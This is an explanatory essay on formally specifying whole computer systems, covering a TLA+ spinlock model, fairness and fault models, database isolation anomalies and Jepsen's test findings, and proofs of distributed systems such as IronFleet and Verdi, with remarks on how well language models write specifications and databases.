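# Specifying the behaviour of whole computer systems, and whether AI can do it

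## What a statement about a whole system has to contain

In software engineering, a specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Every check of a system compares it with such a statement, even if the statement exists only in an engineer's head. A specification for a small piece of code can be one line long. For a database that runs on hundreds of machines, it has to cover how the copies of the data must agree, what happens when two requests conflict, and what the system must still do for its users while some of the machines are down. Most systems have no specification this complete, largely because writing one takes so much work. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that formally describing a real system takes months to years of expert effort.

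This matters more now that engineers hand work to language models, AI systems such as Claude and GPT that write text and code. Writing a program at least forces an engineer to think about what it should do. An engineer who delegates the work needs a statement of what the system must do, both to tell the language model what to build and to judge the result.

Specialists disagree about what counts as a specification. In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods (the use of mathematics to describe and check programs) met for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that some participants meant a particular kind of document describing expected behaviour, while others would have counted nearly anything that engineers produce, including code. The group gave up on a definition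 and agreed to discuss the properties of specifications instead, such as how formal or readable they are. The narrow sense is the useful one for checking a system, because code that serves as its own specification is correct whatever it does.

### A lock in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for specifying concurrent systems, in which several activities run at once, and distributed systems, in which they run on separate machines. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed it in the 1990s. A TLA+ specification consists of a formal model, which describes the system's states and steps mathematically, and the properties that the model must satisfy.

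A spinlock is about the smallest system worth describing this way. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that proceed side by side and share memory. This can cause errors when two threads change the same data at the same moment, so a lock lets in only one thread at a time. With a spinlock, a thread that finds the lock taken keeps trying until it succeeds. The example here comes from Asterinas, an operating system written in the programming language Rust. A language model wrote the TLA+ description for SysMoBench, a benchmark of whether language models can describe real systems. The Rust code stores a single true-or-false value. To take the lock, a thread uses a compare-and-exchange, a processor operation that checks whether the value is false and, if so, makes it true, in one indivisible step.

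The TLA+ text begins with what there is and how it starts:

```
CONSTANTS Threads
VARIABLES lock_state, pc
Init ==
  lock_state = FALSE /\ pc = [t \in Threads |-> "idle"]
```

`Threads` is the set of threads, and the text does not specify its size. The two state variables are `lock_state`, which is true when some thread has the lock, and `pc`, which records how far each thread has got. A state of the system is one assignment of values to these variables. `Init` is the initial condition that the lock is free and every thread is idle (`/\` means "and").

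Next come the actions, the kinds of step the system can take.

```
StartLock(t) ==
  /\ pc[t] = "idle"
  /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "trying_blocking"]
  /\ lock_state' = lock_state
```

The line on `pc[t]` is a condition that allows thread `t` to take this step only when it is idle. A prime marks a value after the step, so the other lines describe the next state. Thread `t` moves to "trying_blocking", the other threads stay where they were, and the lock does not change. Without the last line, which looks redundant, the formula would allow the lock to take any value.

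```
Acquire(t) ==
  /\ pc[t] \in {"trying_blocking", "spinning"}
  /\ IF lock_state = FALSE
     THEN /\ lock_state' = TRUE
          /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "locked"]
     ELSE /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "spinning"]
          /\ lock_state' = lock_state
Unlock(t) ==
  /\ pc[t] = "locked"
  /\ lock_state' = FALSE
  /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "idle"]
```

A thread that tries for a free lock gets it, and otherwise it spins. A thread that holds the lock can release it and go back to being idle. Two definitions remain:

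```
Next == \E t \in Threads:
  StartLock(t) \/ Acquire(t) \/ Unlock(t)
MutualExclusion ==
  Cardinality({t \in Threads : pc[t] = "locked"}) <= 1
```

`Next` combines the actions into one formula, which allows any step in which some thread `t` starts, tries or (`\/`) unlocks. Nothing determines which thread goes next, so this short text covers every possible ordering. `MutualExclusion` counts the threads that hold the lock and requires at most one. It is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

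Each action is atomic, meaning that no other thread can act partway through it. If `Acquire` instead read the lock in one step and wrote it in another, thread A could find the lock free, and thread B could find it free too before A writes. Both would then write TRUE and proceed, violating mutual exclusion. This happens in four of the six possible orders of the two reads and two writes. A tester who ran one thread to completion and then the other would see only the two orders that work.

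### Safety, liveness and fairness

Mutual exclusion is a safety property, meaning a statement that something bad never happens. If a run of the system violates it, some finite part of the run is enough to show the violation. But a lock that never admits any thread also satisfies mutual exclusion, as Lamport points out in *Liveness*, a chapter of an online TLA+ course. To rule out that lock, an engineer needs a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines this precisely: a property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it. So no log file, however long, is enough by itself to prove that a waiting thread will never get the lock.

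Cheng and colleagues list five properties for the spinlock. Three are safety properties: at most one thread holds the lock, the lock variable correctly records whether a thread holds the lock, and the threads are never all stuck spinning at once. The other two are liveness properties: every thread that acquires the lock eventually releases it, and the system eventually reaches a state in which all threads are idle.

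The short text above does not guarantee that a thread ever releases the lock, because it describes which steps a thread may take but does not require any thread to take one. Wayne, in *Weak and Strong Fairness*, explains this with a clock that ticks from noon to one and from one to two, and then stops for good. Unless the specification forbids this, the property "the time is eventually three o'clock" fails. TLA+ always allows steps in which nothing changes, so from some point on a run can consist only of such steps.

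The remedy is a fairness assumption. A fuller formal model of the same lock ends with this line:

```
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_Vars /\ \A t \in Threads: WF_Vars(Unlock(t))
```

The system starts in `Init`, every step is either a `Next` step or changes nothing, and for every thread the action `Unlock` is weakly fair (`WF`). Weak fairness means that if an action stays possible without interruption, it eventually happens. Once a thread has the lock, no other thread can prevent it from releasing the lock, so weak fairness is enough to guarantee the release.

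Weak fairness does not guarantee that a waiting thread will ever get the lock. Lamport works through a similar lock in which every step is weakly fair, and the checking tool finds a run where one process waits forever while others enter and leave. The waiting process could take the lock whenever it comes free, but another process always takes it first. Weak fairness never applies because the step does not stay possible. Strong fairness would help, since it requires a step that becomes possible again and again to happen eventually, but that is a lot to assume of a real machine. Wayne notes that Microsoft's thread scheduler does not provide it, and the Asterinas code keeps no queue of waiting threads that could compensate.

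### The fault model

A fault model is the list of failures that a specification assumes can occur. A machine might crash and stay down, or it might crash and restart without the contents of its memory. In the worst case, called a Byzantine fault, it might do anything, including sending different false messages to different machines. A network might delay, duplicate, reorder or lose messages.

In TLA+, such failures are actions like any others. Ongaro's *raft.tla* (2014) specifies Raft, a widely used algorithm by which several machines agree on one sequence of operations. It includes `Restart`, `DuplicateMessage` and `DropMessage` alongside the ordinary steps. One modified copy comes with instructions for running the checking tool with all three disabled. If that run finds no errors, the result is informative only about systems in which servers never restart and the network never loses or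 repeats a message.

The spinlock has no failure actions, but its fairness clause contains a fault model. Assuming that `Unlock` eventually happens means assuming that a thread never dies while it holds the lock. If one did, all the others would spin forever. Without the clause, the formal model allows a thread to die this way, which makes the release property false. The engineer has to either assume that the holder survives or design a way for another thread to recover the lock.

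### Every ordering of the steps

Most code that programmers test day to day consists of functions, which have a simpler kind of specification that relates one input to one output. For example, a sorting function, given any list, must return the same elements in ascending order, by any method. Mutual exclusion does not fit this form, because a single call to lock or unlock cannot violate it. A violation consists of a particular interleaving of calls by different threads.

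The number of interleavings has a formula, which Computer Things' *What makes concurrency so hard?* (2024) sets out. If the processes take p₁, p₂, … steps, the number of possible orderings is

(p₁ + p₂ + …)! / (p₁! × p₂! × …)

Two processes of 10 steps each have 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orderings. Three have 30!/(10! × 10! × 10!), or about 5.55 trillion. A test rig that ran a million orderings a second would need about 64 days to run all the orderings for three processes. These counts are for steps that have only one outcome each. If one step can end in three ways, such as with either of two messages or with a crash, the count triples.

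Ordinary testing therefore covers only a tiny fraction of what a concurrent system can do. That fraction is also unrepresentative, because the hardware and the other programs on the machine influence which orderings occur. Lamport, in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2026), warns that a concurrent program can run correctly for years and then start to fail often after a small change to the computer or to an unrelated program on it. Lamport's definition of correctness requires every possible execution to satisfy the property, so a program that does the right thing 99.99% of the time in tests is not correct.

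### Model checking and what to leave out

Model checking makes this requirement manageable by examining states instead of orderings. A model checker (usually TLC for TLA+) starts from the initial states, finds every state reachable in one step, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. It checks the invariants in every state. If a state records just the position of each process, three processes of 10 steps each have only 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combined states, and the 5.55 trillion orderings are different routes through them.

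When a property fails, the model checker prints a trace showing the steps that led to the failure. A trace is a recorded sequence of states or events from one run. For a liveness property, it typically ends in a loop that the system could repeat forever. In *Model Checking* (2009), their Turing Award lecture, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis describe these traces, called counterexamples, as invaluable for debugging and report that some people use model checking only for this.

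However, the states multiply too. A system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states, and a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ. Specialists call this state-space explosion. The spinlock, whose only shared data is one bit, is small enough to work out by hand. When one thread holds the lock, each of the others is idle, trying or spinning, which gives n × 3ⁿ⁻¹ possible states. When the lock is free, there are 3ⁿ − 1, because the threads cannot all be spinning: a thread begins to spin only while another holds the lock. Two threads therefore have 14 reachable states, three have 53, ten have 255,878, and twenty have about 26.7 billion.

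Better algorithms have made it possible to check much larger systems. Emerson and colleagues report compact representations that handle more than 10¹²⁰ states for systems with considerable regularity, such as circuits. They also note that the explosion in the number of states is unavoidable in the worst case if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. In practice, engineers check small instances. The configuration for the fuller spinlock, for example, uses three threads. Lamport considers such checks very effective at finding errors, but engineers must still judge whether a pass with three threads justifies confidence about three hundred.

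The other way to limit the number of states is to describe less of the system. Cheng and colleagues tell the language model to keep the spinlock's lock and unlock operations, the atomic compare-and-exchange, and the spinning, and to leave out details such as debug formatting and the Rust mechanism that releases the lock automatically. Choosing what to keep is easy for a lock, but it may take most of the effort for larger systems. InformIT's *Using TLA+ to Write Specifications for an Asynchronous Interface*, which presents a chapter of Lamport's TLA+ textbook, calls the choice of abstraction the hardest part of writing a specification.

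If a simplified formal model can imitate every step of the full system, then any property that holds on all runs of the model also holds on all runs of the system, even if the model can take extra steps. Emerson and colleagues explain this theorem. The extra steps can cause false alarms, which are counterexamples that the real system could never produce. There is no such guarantee when an omission removes possible steps. The formal model of the spinlock merges two Rust functions into the single action `Acquire`, which is sound because the processor compares and exchanges in one step. If the Rust code had read the lock and then written it in a separate step, the same merger would have removed the orderings in which the lock fails, and the model checker would have passed a broken lock.

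### Three gaps

A successful check establishes that a formal model satisfies a written property under certain assumptions about failure. People usually want to know whether the running system does what they need. There are three ways a check can succeed even though the system doesn't do that.

One gap lies between what people want and the property they wrote down. In a small example from the spinlock list, the property is "The system eventually reaches a state where all threads are idle." Read literally, this is true immediately, because all threads are idle in the initial state. If it means that the system returns to such a state again and again, a correct lock under constant demand will violate it. The English sentence allows either reading, and TLC will check whichever formula it is given. Software can detect requirements that contradict one another, but completeness is harder. Emerson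 and colleagues report no consensus on what it would mean for a set of requirements to omit nothing important. Chechik and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl participants who discussed quality also found too few shared definitions in that area, partly because some of the relevant attributes depend on an informal understanding of the world the system serves.

Another gap lies between the formal model and the code. Raft has a public TLA+ specification and a detailed guide for implementers, yet Lim, a technical writer at the testing company Antithesis, reports that every Raft implementation the company has tested had bugs, which showed up as violations of Raft's main invariant. Antithesis sells such testing and has an interest in the result, but the result is unsurprising because programmers write the code by hand and can make mistakes even when the design is correct. Engineers call agreement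 between a formal model and its code conformance. They usually test it by recording traces from the running code and replaying them in the formal model. If the model has no sequence of steps that matches a trace, either the model or the code is wrong. If every trace has a match, the test has shown agreement only for the recorded runs.

The last gap is between the failures a specification assumes and those that happen. Even if the specified property is the right one and the code matches the formal model exactly, the system may still violate that property. For example, a storage system may be designed to tolerate the loss of any one of its three machines because its designers assumed that machines fail independently. If two of the machines share a power supply, a single power failure can take down both.

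## Database isolation: a consistency guarantee whose standard was ambiguous

Machines that hold copies of the same data can disagree even when nothing has failed, because a change takes time to travel from one to another. A similar problem arises on a single machine that runs many transactions at once. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as the two halves of a bank transfer. It ends by committing, which makes its changes permanent, or by rolling back, which undoes them. A consistency guarantee specifies what a read may return while other clients are writing. Isolation is the part of that guarantee that covers how much one transaction may be affected by another that is still running.

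The official standard that has covered database isolation since 1992 turned out to be ambiguous, and databases in use in 2026 still break the guarantees that their makers advertise. This happened even though databases ought to be a favourable case for specification, since they have an official standard and researchers were already defining degrees of consistency in the 1970s.

### Linearizability and serializability

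Linearizability is the usual requirement for a single piece of shared data. Each operation must appear to happen all at once, at some moment between its start and its end. Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing defined it in 1990 in terms of histories, which are traces of operations by several clients. *Mechanized Metatheory of Forward Reasoning for End-to-End Linearizability Proofs* (2025) restates the definition in terms of swaps. A history is linearizable if repeatedly swapping only operations that overlap in time can turn it into a sequence that would be correct if the operations ran one at a time. If an operation never finished, perhaps because the client crashed, one may assume either that it took effect or that it did not.

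Suppose that x starts at 0 and three clients use it:

```
A: write x = 1      from 0 ms to 10 ms
B: read x, gets 1   from 2 ms to 4 ms
C: read x, gets 0   from 6 ms to 8 ms
```

Both reads overlap the write, so either result would be linearizable on its own, but the two together are not. B got the new value, so the write had taken effect by 4 ms. C started at 6 ms, so it should have got the new value too. This can happen if B reads from a copy that has received the write and C reads from one that has not.

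*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines serializability with a dependency graph whose nodes are transactions. Two operations conflict if they come from different transactions, touch the same item, and at least one is a write. Each conflict adds an arrow from the transaction that acted earlier to the one that acted later. A history is serializable if its graph is the same as that of some history in which the transactions run one at a time. This is the case exactly when the arrows form no cycle.

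The three-client history is serializable if each operation is its own transaction, because the order C, A, B explains every result. Linearizability requires that order to agree with real time, but serializability does not. However, linearizability does not protect groups of operations. For example, two transactions might both read a balance of 100, one to add 30 and the other to add 20. The second writes 120 and commits, then the first writes 130 and commits. Each read and write behaved correctly, but any serial order would have ended at 150. This is called a lost update. A strictly serializable database prevents both kinds of failure by running transactions as if one at a time, in an order that respects real time.

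### What the ANSI standard left open

Serializability slows a database down, because transactions may have to wait for each other or restart. The 1992 ANSI standard for SQL, the language programmers use to instruct most databases, therefore lets them choose among four isolation levels. Most products enforced isolation with locks, but the committee wanted a definition that would also allow other methods. It described three unwanted phenomena in English and defined each level mainly by which of them it forbids.

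In a dirty read, a transaction reads a value that another transaction has written but not yet committed. In a fuzzy read, a transaction reads an item twice and gets different values because another transaction changed the item and committed between the two reads. In a phantom, a transaction repeats a search and gets a different set of rows because another transaction added a matching row between the two searches.

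| Level | Dirty read | Fuzzy read | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Uncommitted | possible | possible | possible |
| Read Committed | forbidden | possible | possible |
| Repeatable Read | forbidden | forbidden | possible |
| Serializable | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Berenson and colleagues showed that the English permits two readings. The standard describes a dirty read roughly as follows: T1 modifies an item, T2 reads it before T1 commits or rolls back, and if T1 then rolls back, T2 has read something that never existed. It is unclear whether the rollback is part of what the level forbids or only explains why the rest is dangerous. Write w1[x] for a write of x by transaction 1, r2[x] for a read by transaction 2, and c and a for commit and rollback (abort). The two readings are then

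strict: w1[x] … r2[x] … (a1 and c2, in either order)

broad: w1[x] … r2[x] … (c1 or a1)

The difference matters for a transfer of 40 between two accounts that hold 50 each:

```
T1: read x = 50, write x = 10
T2: read x = 10, read y = 50, commit
T1: read y = 50, write y = 90, commit
```

T2 adds up the accounts halfway through the transfer and gets 60 instead of 100. Under the strict reading, this is not a dirty read, because T1 never rolled back. It is also not a fuzzy read or a phantom, because T2 read nothing twice. The strict reading of the table therefore allows this history at every isolation level, including the highest, while the broad reading forbids it from Read Committed upwards. Berenson and colleagues construct similar histories for the other two phenomena and conclude that the committee must have meant the broad readings.

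Even under the broad readings, the table omits dirty writes, in which one transaction overwrites another's uncommitted value. Suppose transaction T1 sets x and y to 1, and transaction T2 sets both to 2. If T1 writes x, T2 writes both, and T1 then writes y, the database ends with x = 2 and y = 1. Even the weakest locking systems prevented dirty writes, because a database that allows them cannot reliably roll back a transaction.

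A separate clause of the standard also requires Serializable, the top level, to provide what is "commonly known as fully serializable execution". Forbidding the three phenomena in the table is not enough to guarantee this. But the table is more prominent than the clause, and Berenson and colleagues report that many people thought forbidding the phenomena was enough.

### Two doctors on call

Snapshot isolation, which Berenson and colleagues defined in the same paper, shows why. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data committed before it started. It sees its own writes but none from transactions that run alongside it. When a transaction tries to commit, the database rolls it back if another transaction has written any of the same items and committed since it started. This rule, called first-committer-wins, prevents lost updates. The snapshot rules out all three ANSI phenomena in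 their strict readings, so by the table alone snapshot isolation would qualify as Serializable.

Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob are on call, and both ask to leave at the same moment. Each request runs a transaction that counts the doctors on call and, if there are at least two, removes the one who asked.

```
T1: read Alice = on, Bob = on     T2: read Alice = on, Bob = on
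T1: write Alice = off             T2: write Bob = off
T1: commit                        T2: commit
```

Both transactions count two doctors. T1 writes only Alice's row and T2 writes only Bob's, so there is no conflict under first-committer-wins and both commit, leaving nobody on call. If the transactions had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have counted only one doctor and left its row unchanged. Berenson and colleagues call this anomaly write skew, and illustrate it with bank accounts that may individually go negative as long as their sum does not.

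Each transaction in the example is correct when it runs alone, so a reviewer who reads the code, or a tester who runs the requests one at a time, will find nothing wrong. The invariant "at least one doctor is on call" fails only because of a property of the database, and whether that counts as a database bug depends on which guarantee the hospital was promised. Under snapshot isolation, the engineer has to prevent the failure in the application. One way is to make each transaction also write to the row it would otherwise only read, so that their writes overlap and the database rejects one of the transactions.

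*TOKI* (2026), a paper about memory for AI agents, reports an experiment on PostgreSQL 17.10, a widely used open-source database, with 30 runs of two simultaneous writers at each isolation level. Read Committed allowed all four anomalies tested. Snapshot isolation prevented lost updates and read skew (in which a transaction sees one of two related items before a change and the other after it), but only the serializable level also prevented write skew and phantoms.

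PostgreSQL calls snapshot isolation "Repeatable Read". Berenson and colleagues' corrected definition of Repeatable Read forbids write skew between individual rows, but snapshot isolation allows it, so a hospital that chose the level by that definition could still end up with no doctor on call. The naming in earlier versions was more misleading. Jepsen, a company that tests databases against their makers' claims, notes that before version 9.1 PostgreSQL's "serializable" level was snapshot isolation.

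### Definitions by cycles

Berenson and colleagues acknowledged that, for databases that keep a single version of each item, the broad phenomena in their repair are equivalent to locking rules. The committee had used phenomena to avoid prescribing locks. Forbidding the broad fuzzy read, for example, means that no other transaction may overwrite an item while a transaction that has read it is still open. A database that uses another method might allow the overwrite and still produce a serializable result, yet it would fail the definition.

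Adya, Liskov and O'Neil resolved this in 2000, in *Generalized Isolation Level Definitions*, by returning to the dependency graph. They use three kinds of arrow. A write-write arrow runs from a transaction to one that overwrites its value, and a write-read arrow runs to one that reads its value. A read-write arrow runs from a transaction that read a version of an item to the one that wrote the next version. The isolation levels differ in which cycles they forbid. Read Committed forbids cycles made only of write-write and write-read arrows, along with reads of values that the writing transaction later rolled back or replaced. Serializability forbids every cycle. These definitions apply whether the database uses locks, snapshots or something else.

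In the hospital example, T1 read Bob's row before T2 changed it, and T2 read Alice's row before T1 changed it. The graph is a cycle of two read-write arrows, which violates serializability. Snapshot isolation allows a cycle only if it contains two read-write arrows in a row, as this one does. Let s be the time a transaction takes its snapshot and c the time it commits. T1's snapshot excludes T2's change, so s₁ < c₂, and T2's snapshot excludes T1's change, so s₂ < c₁. Both inequalities hold if, for example, the transactions take their snapshots at times 1 and 2 and commit at times 3 and 4, so this cycle can occur under snapshot isolation.

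Definitions of this kind are precise enough for a program to apply to a recorded history, and Jepsen does this with a checker called Elle. Jepsen's tests run many random transactions on lists of numbers. A transaction can read a list or append a number that no other transaction uses. If a read returns 6 and then 3, 6 was appended before 3, so Elle can work out the order of the writes from the lists. It then draws the arrows and searches for cycles that the advertised level forbids.

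### MariaDB Galera Cluster

MariaDB is a popular open-source SQL database, and Galera Cluster is its system for keeping copies of a database on several machines that all accept writes. Kingsbury (2026), in *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, had trouble finding out what Galera Cluster guarantees. The Galera documentation mentioned isolation levels only once, under the heading "Transaction size" on a page of tips about converting to Galera, where it placed the system "between Serializable and Repeatable Read". That is hard to interpret because MariaDB's own Repeatable Read used to allow fuzzy reads and is now supposed to provide snapshot isolation.

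Kingsbury tested clusters of three machines, sometimes while crashing or pausing processes or cutting network connections. Lost updates occurred even without these faults. In one run, a transaction read row 468, found nothing and appended 3, while another appended 6. Every later read of the row began with 6, then 3, so the 6 had been added between the first transaction's read and its write. The first-committer-wins rule should have stopped one of the two transactions. Both snapshot isolation and Repeatable Read forbid this result, so the vague wording made no difference here. A separate anomaly, the one in the three-client history above, appeared every few minutes. A transaction that started after another had committed did not see the other's change.

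The cluster also lost committed data. MariaDB's documentation recommended a setting under which a machine confirms a transaction before the data is safely on disk, on the grounds that the machine can recover lost data from another. The fault model behind this advice leaves out the possibility that all the machines crash at about the same time. When Kingsbury caused such crashes, one cluster lost nine confirmed values in a one-minute run. A safer setting made losses much rarer, but they still occurred once every few hours of testing with crashes and network failures.

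All four problems were unresolved when Kingsbury published the analysis in March 2026. MariaDB's *Galera* ticket for the lost update lists an engineer and a maintenance slot in the third quarter of that year. Kingsbury wrote in the ticket that the test finds "a few instances each day", which suggests that an ordinary test suite would easily miss the fault.

### Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL

Amazon Web Services runs PostgreSQL for customers through a service called RDS. In one configuration, a primary machine handles writes, and replicas holding copies of the data can answer reads. The strongest isolation level available on all the machines is snapshot isolation. In *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, Kingsbury (2025) ran about 150 writing and 1,600 read-only transactions per second on healthy clusters, without introducing any faults. Violations of snapshot isolation appeared every few minutes,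 in every version from 13.15 to 17.4.

One of them involved four transactions and two rows. T1 appended 9 to row 89, and T2 saw it. T3 appended 11 to row 90, and T4 saw that. But T2 did not see T3's change, and T4 did not see T1's. In timestamps:

- T2 saw T1's change, so c₁ < s₂.
- T2 missed T3's change, so s₂ < c₃.
- T4 saw T3's change, so c₃ < s₄.
- T4 missed T1's change, so s₄ < c₁.

Together these require c₁ to be earlier than itself. Jaffray, who writes a newsletter about databases, draws the same example as a graph. The graph has two read-write arrows, like the hospital's, but other arrows separate them, which snapshot isolation forbids. The anomaly is called a long fork because two observers see the data develop along different branches.

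AWS confirmed the finding. In AWS's *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*, Sergey Melnik explains that PostgreSQL first records a commit in the log and then, in a separate step, removes the transaction from a list of pending transactions. New snapshots on the primary exclude every transaction still on that list. Transactions can therefore become visible on the primary in a different order from the log, while on replicas they become visible in log order. Melnik says that self-managed PostgreSQL clusters behave the same way, and that PostgreSQL's developers had discussed the problem since at least 2013. The proposed fix requires several patches.

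Melnik also argues that the anomaly rarely affects applications. That is plausible, because a program has to compare unrelated rows across machines to notice it, though AWS has an obvious interest in the conclusion. More importantly, the anomaly does not occur on a single machine, so a database that provided snapshot isolation stopped providing it when a replica was added. Kingsbury had not seen the anomaly in standard PostgreSQL, and Melnik writes that the results seen on the primary would comply with snapshot isolation if there were no replica and nobody could see the log.

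Testers can also get the guarantee wrong. In May 2026, Kingsbury reported an apparent serializability violation in PostgreSQL 18.4 to its developers, in *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE*. Andrey Borodin, a developer who replied, noticed that the test ran single-operation transactions without setting their isolation level. The anomaly disappeared when the right level was set for the whole session. While investigating, the developers found other cases that seemed to be violations. In one, a transaction receives an error saying that it cannot be serialized, rolls back only its latest part, and commits the rest. Borodin was unsure whether to call this a bug, since the documentation does not clearly describe the case. Zsolt Parragi argued that it is one, because the transaction has already observed the data and rolling back cannot change that. Borodin agreed, so the two engineers were still settling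 part of what PostgreSQL's strongest isolation level means, by email, 34 years after the standard.

A weaker guarantee can be acceptable, as long as users can tell which guarantee they have. Many applications run well under snapshot isolation, and MongoDB, another widely used database, has a weaker rule for when an entry counts as committed.

### Language models and isolation

Orkes makes ParticleDB, a database that Jepsen describes as "built for and with AI". *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026), published at the end of October, reports 96 issues, most of which could occur with only one server, one client and no faults. All but ten appeared resolved in the last version Kingsbury tested, but that version still allowed lost updates at its strongest setting, `serializable`. Orkes, which paid for the analysis, claims that a later release fixes the remaining ten.

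There is too little evidence to blame AI for the bugs. Jepsen does not state how much of the code AI wrote, and it had earlier found 21 issues in development builds of Redis-Raft, including total data loss whenever one machine took over from another. ParticleDB lacked a clear statement of what it guaranteed. Its home page advertised a formal proof in TLA+, but no TLA+ specification was available during the collaboration, so Kingsbury could not tell which properties Orkes had proved, or whether they described the database as built. Part of the documentation labelled two settings "Jepsen-safe" without further explanation, which is circular because Jepsen tests databases against their documentation.

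*SpecDB* (2026) describes another database generated by a language model. It ran TPC-C, a standard simulation of order processing, for an hour without errors and about as fast as PostgreSQL. The paper takes this to indicate that the database works correctly under concurrent load, but the test is weak evidence because lost updates and write skew leave wrong data behind without raising an error. MySQL also finished the hour without errors at its default Repeatable Read level, and Jepsen had found lost updates at that level in an earlier release.

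Language models have done well at finding database bugs of a different kind. Argus, the system in *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025), has a language model write pairs of queries that should return the same result, and a prover confirms that they are equivalent. Each pair serves as an oracle, because a database that returns different results for the two queries has a bug. Argus found 41 previously unknown bugs in five heavily tested databases, 36 of them logic bugs, in which the database silently returns a wrong answer. The paper does not describe them as isolation bugs. To detect isolation bugs, an oracle has to check a history of overlapping transactions, as Elle does, instead of comparing the results of two queries.

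Choosing an isolation level is a separate task, in which an engineer usually wants the weakest, and so fastest, level that still makes every execution serializable. *Using Read Promotion and Mixed Isolation Levels for Performant Yet Serializable Execution* (2025) gives conventional algorithms for making this choice when an application's transactions fit certain templates, and proves that no lower level would be safe for all code that fits them. Without such restrictions the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. This limit also applies to language models, though a model might still choose well for most ordinary applications. For programs that fit the templates, the algorithms could provide the correct answers for testing a model.

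More ambitious work gives agents the design too. In *HakiCC* (2026), one agent designs a method of enforcing isolation for a particular workload and another writes the code, which has to pass correctness checks before a language model scores the design. *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with Isolde* (2026) describes a tool that can compare a language model's formal definition of an isolation level with a reference definition and produce a history on which they disagree. The language model can use that history to correct its definition. This works because decades of research have produced reference definitions.

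## Three distributed systems proved correct, and the bugs found in them

A machine-checked proof covers every possible run of a system, while a checker like Elle can judge only recorded runs. The proof is written in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. A proof about the code itself, and not only about a formal model, also rules out mismatches between the model and the code. In 2015 and 2016, three research teams published such proofs for the distributed systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in the three systems.

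### Raft and the three systems

IronFleet and Verdi both replicate a service. Several machines run copies of the same program, and every copy executes the same commands in the same order. If the program is deterministic, the copies stay identical, and clients can treat the group as one machine that keeps working when a few of its members crash. The hard part is agreeing on the order while machines crash and messages go missing.

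Verdi does this with Raft, and IronFleet with MultiPaxos, an older algorithm. In Raft, each machine keeps a log, a numbered list of commands. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and in each term the machines elect at most one leader by majority vote. The leader adds clients' commands to its log and sends them to the other machines. Once a majority of the machines has stored a command, the leader commits it, executes it and replies to the client.

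Any two majorities share at least one machine, as two sets of three must in a group of five. A term can therefore have at most one leader, because a leader needs votes from a majority and no machine votes for two candidates in the same term. The overlap also protects committed commands when a leader crashes. Each committed command is stored on at least one machine that votes for the next leader, and machines don't vote for a candidate whose log is less advanced than their own.

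*Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) presented a framework for writing distributed systems in Coq, a tool for writing and checking proofs. The programmer chooses a fault model, and the proof holds for that model. The early proof for Raft assumed several invariants without proving them. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues completed the proof in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*. In their fault model, the network can reorder, duplicate, delay or drop any message, and machines can crash and restart. They proved that their Raft code is linearizable under these faults, which took 90 invariants and about 50,000 lines of proof for 530 lines of code. They left liveness for future work, so the proof does not show that the system ever replies.

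*Chapar* provides a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, for a key-value store, a simple database that keeps one value under each key. Causal consistency means that anyone who can see an update can also see every update it depended on. Lesani, Bell and Chlipala give the example of Alice uploading a photo and then posting a message about it. Without causal consistency, Bob could read the message before the photo reached his copy of the data. Lesani and colleagues proved this safety property for two published designs, and also built a model checker for the programs that use the store.

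IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, consists of a replication library and a key-value store that spreads its data over several machines. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues proved liveness as well as safety. A client that keeps sending a request to all the machines eventually gets a reply, provided that a majority of them keep running without exhausting their memory, messages between them eventually arrive promptly, and a few other conditions hold.

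By Fonseca and colleagues' count, IronFleet has 34,000 lines, Verdi 54,000 and Chapar 20,000, most of them proof.

### Refinement

All three teams relied on refinement, a proof that a detailed system does only what a simpler description allows. Hawblitzel and colleagues illustrate it with a lock that machines pass among themselves. In the simple description, which leaves out messages, the state is a list of the machines that have held the lock so far, and the only step is to add a machine to the end of the list.

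In the detailed description, each machine records whether it holds the lock, along with a number that goes up by one at each handover. The holder gives up the lock by sending a transfer message, and the receiver then announces that it has the lock. A refinement function assigns a list to every state of the detailed system:

```
Detailed system                          List
A holds the lock, number 0               [A]
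A sends B a transfer, number 1           [A]
B accepts and holds the lock, number 1   [A, B]
```

The proof must show that the starting state corresponds to an allowed list, and that every detailed step either makes one or more allowed changes to the list or leaves it unchanged, as sending the transfer does. This requires the invariant that either exactly one machine holds the lock or exactly one transfer message is on its way. If two machines could hold the lock with number 0, each could pass it to a different machine with number 1, and no single list would describe the result.

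IronFleet applies refinement twice. One proof connects the specification to an abstract protocol with unlimited integers and structured messages. Another connects the protocol to code that uses 64-bit integers and sends packets of bytes. Together they show that the code does only what the specification allows. The proofs treat each machine's handling of a message as a single step, although the machines actually work at the same time. Hawblitzel and colleagues argue that the real events can always be rearranged into such steps if each machine finishes receiving before it starts sending. The proof tool checks that the code follows this rule, but the 2015 paper gave only an informal argument that the rule is enough, which makes this link weaker than the rest.

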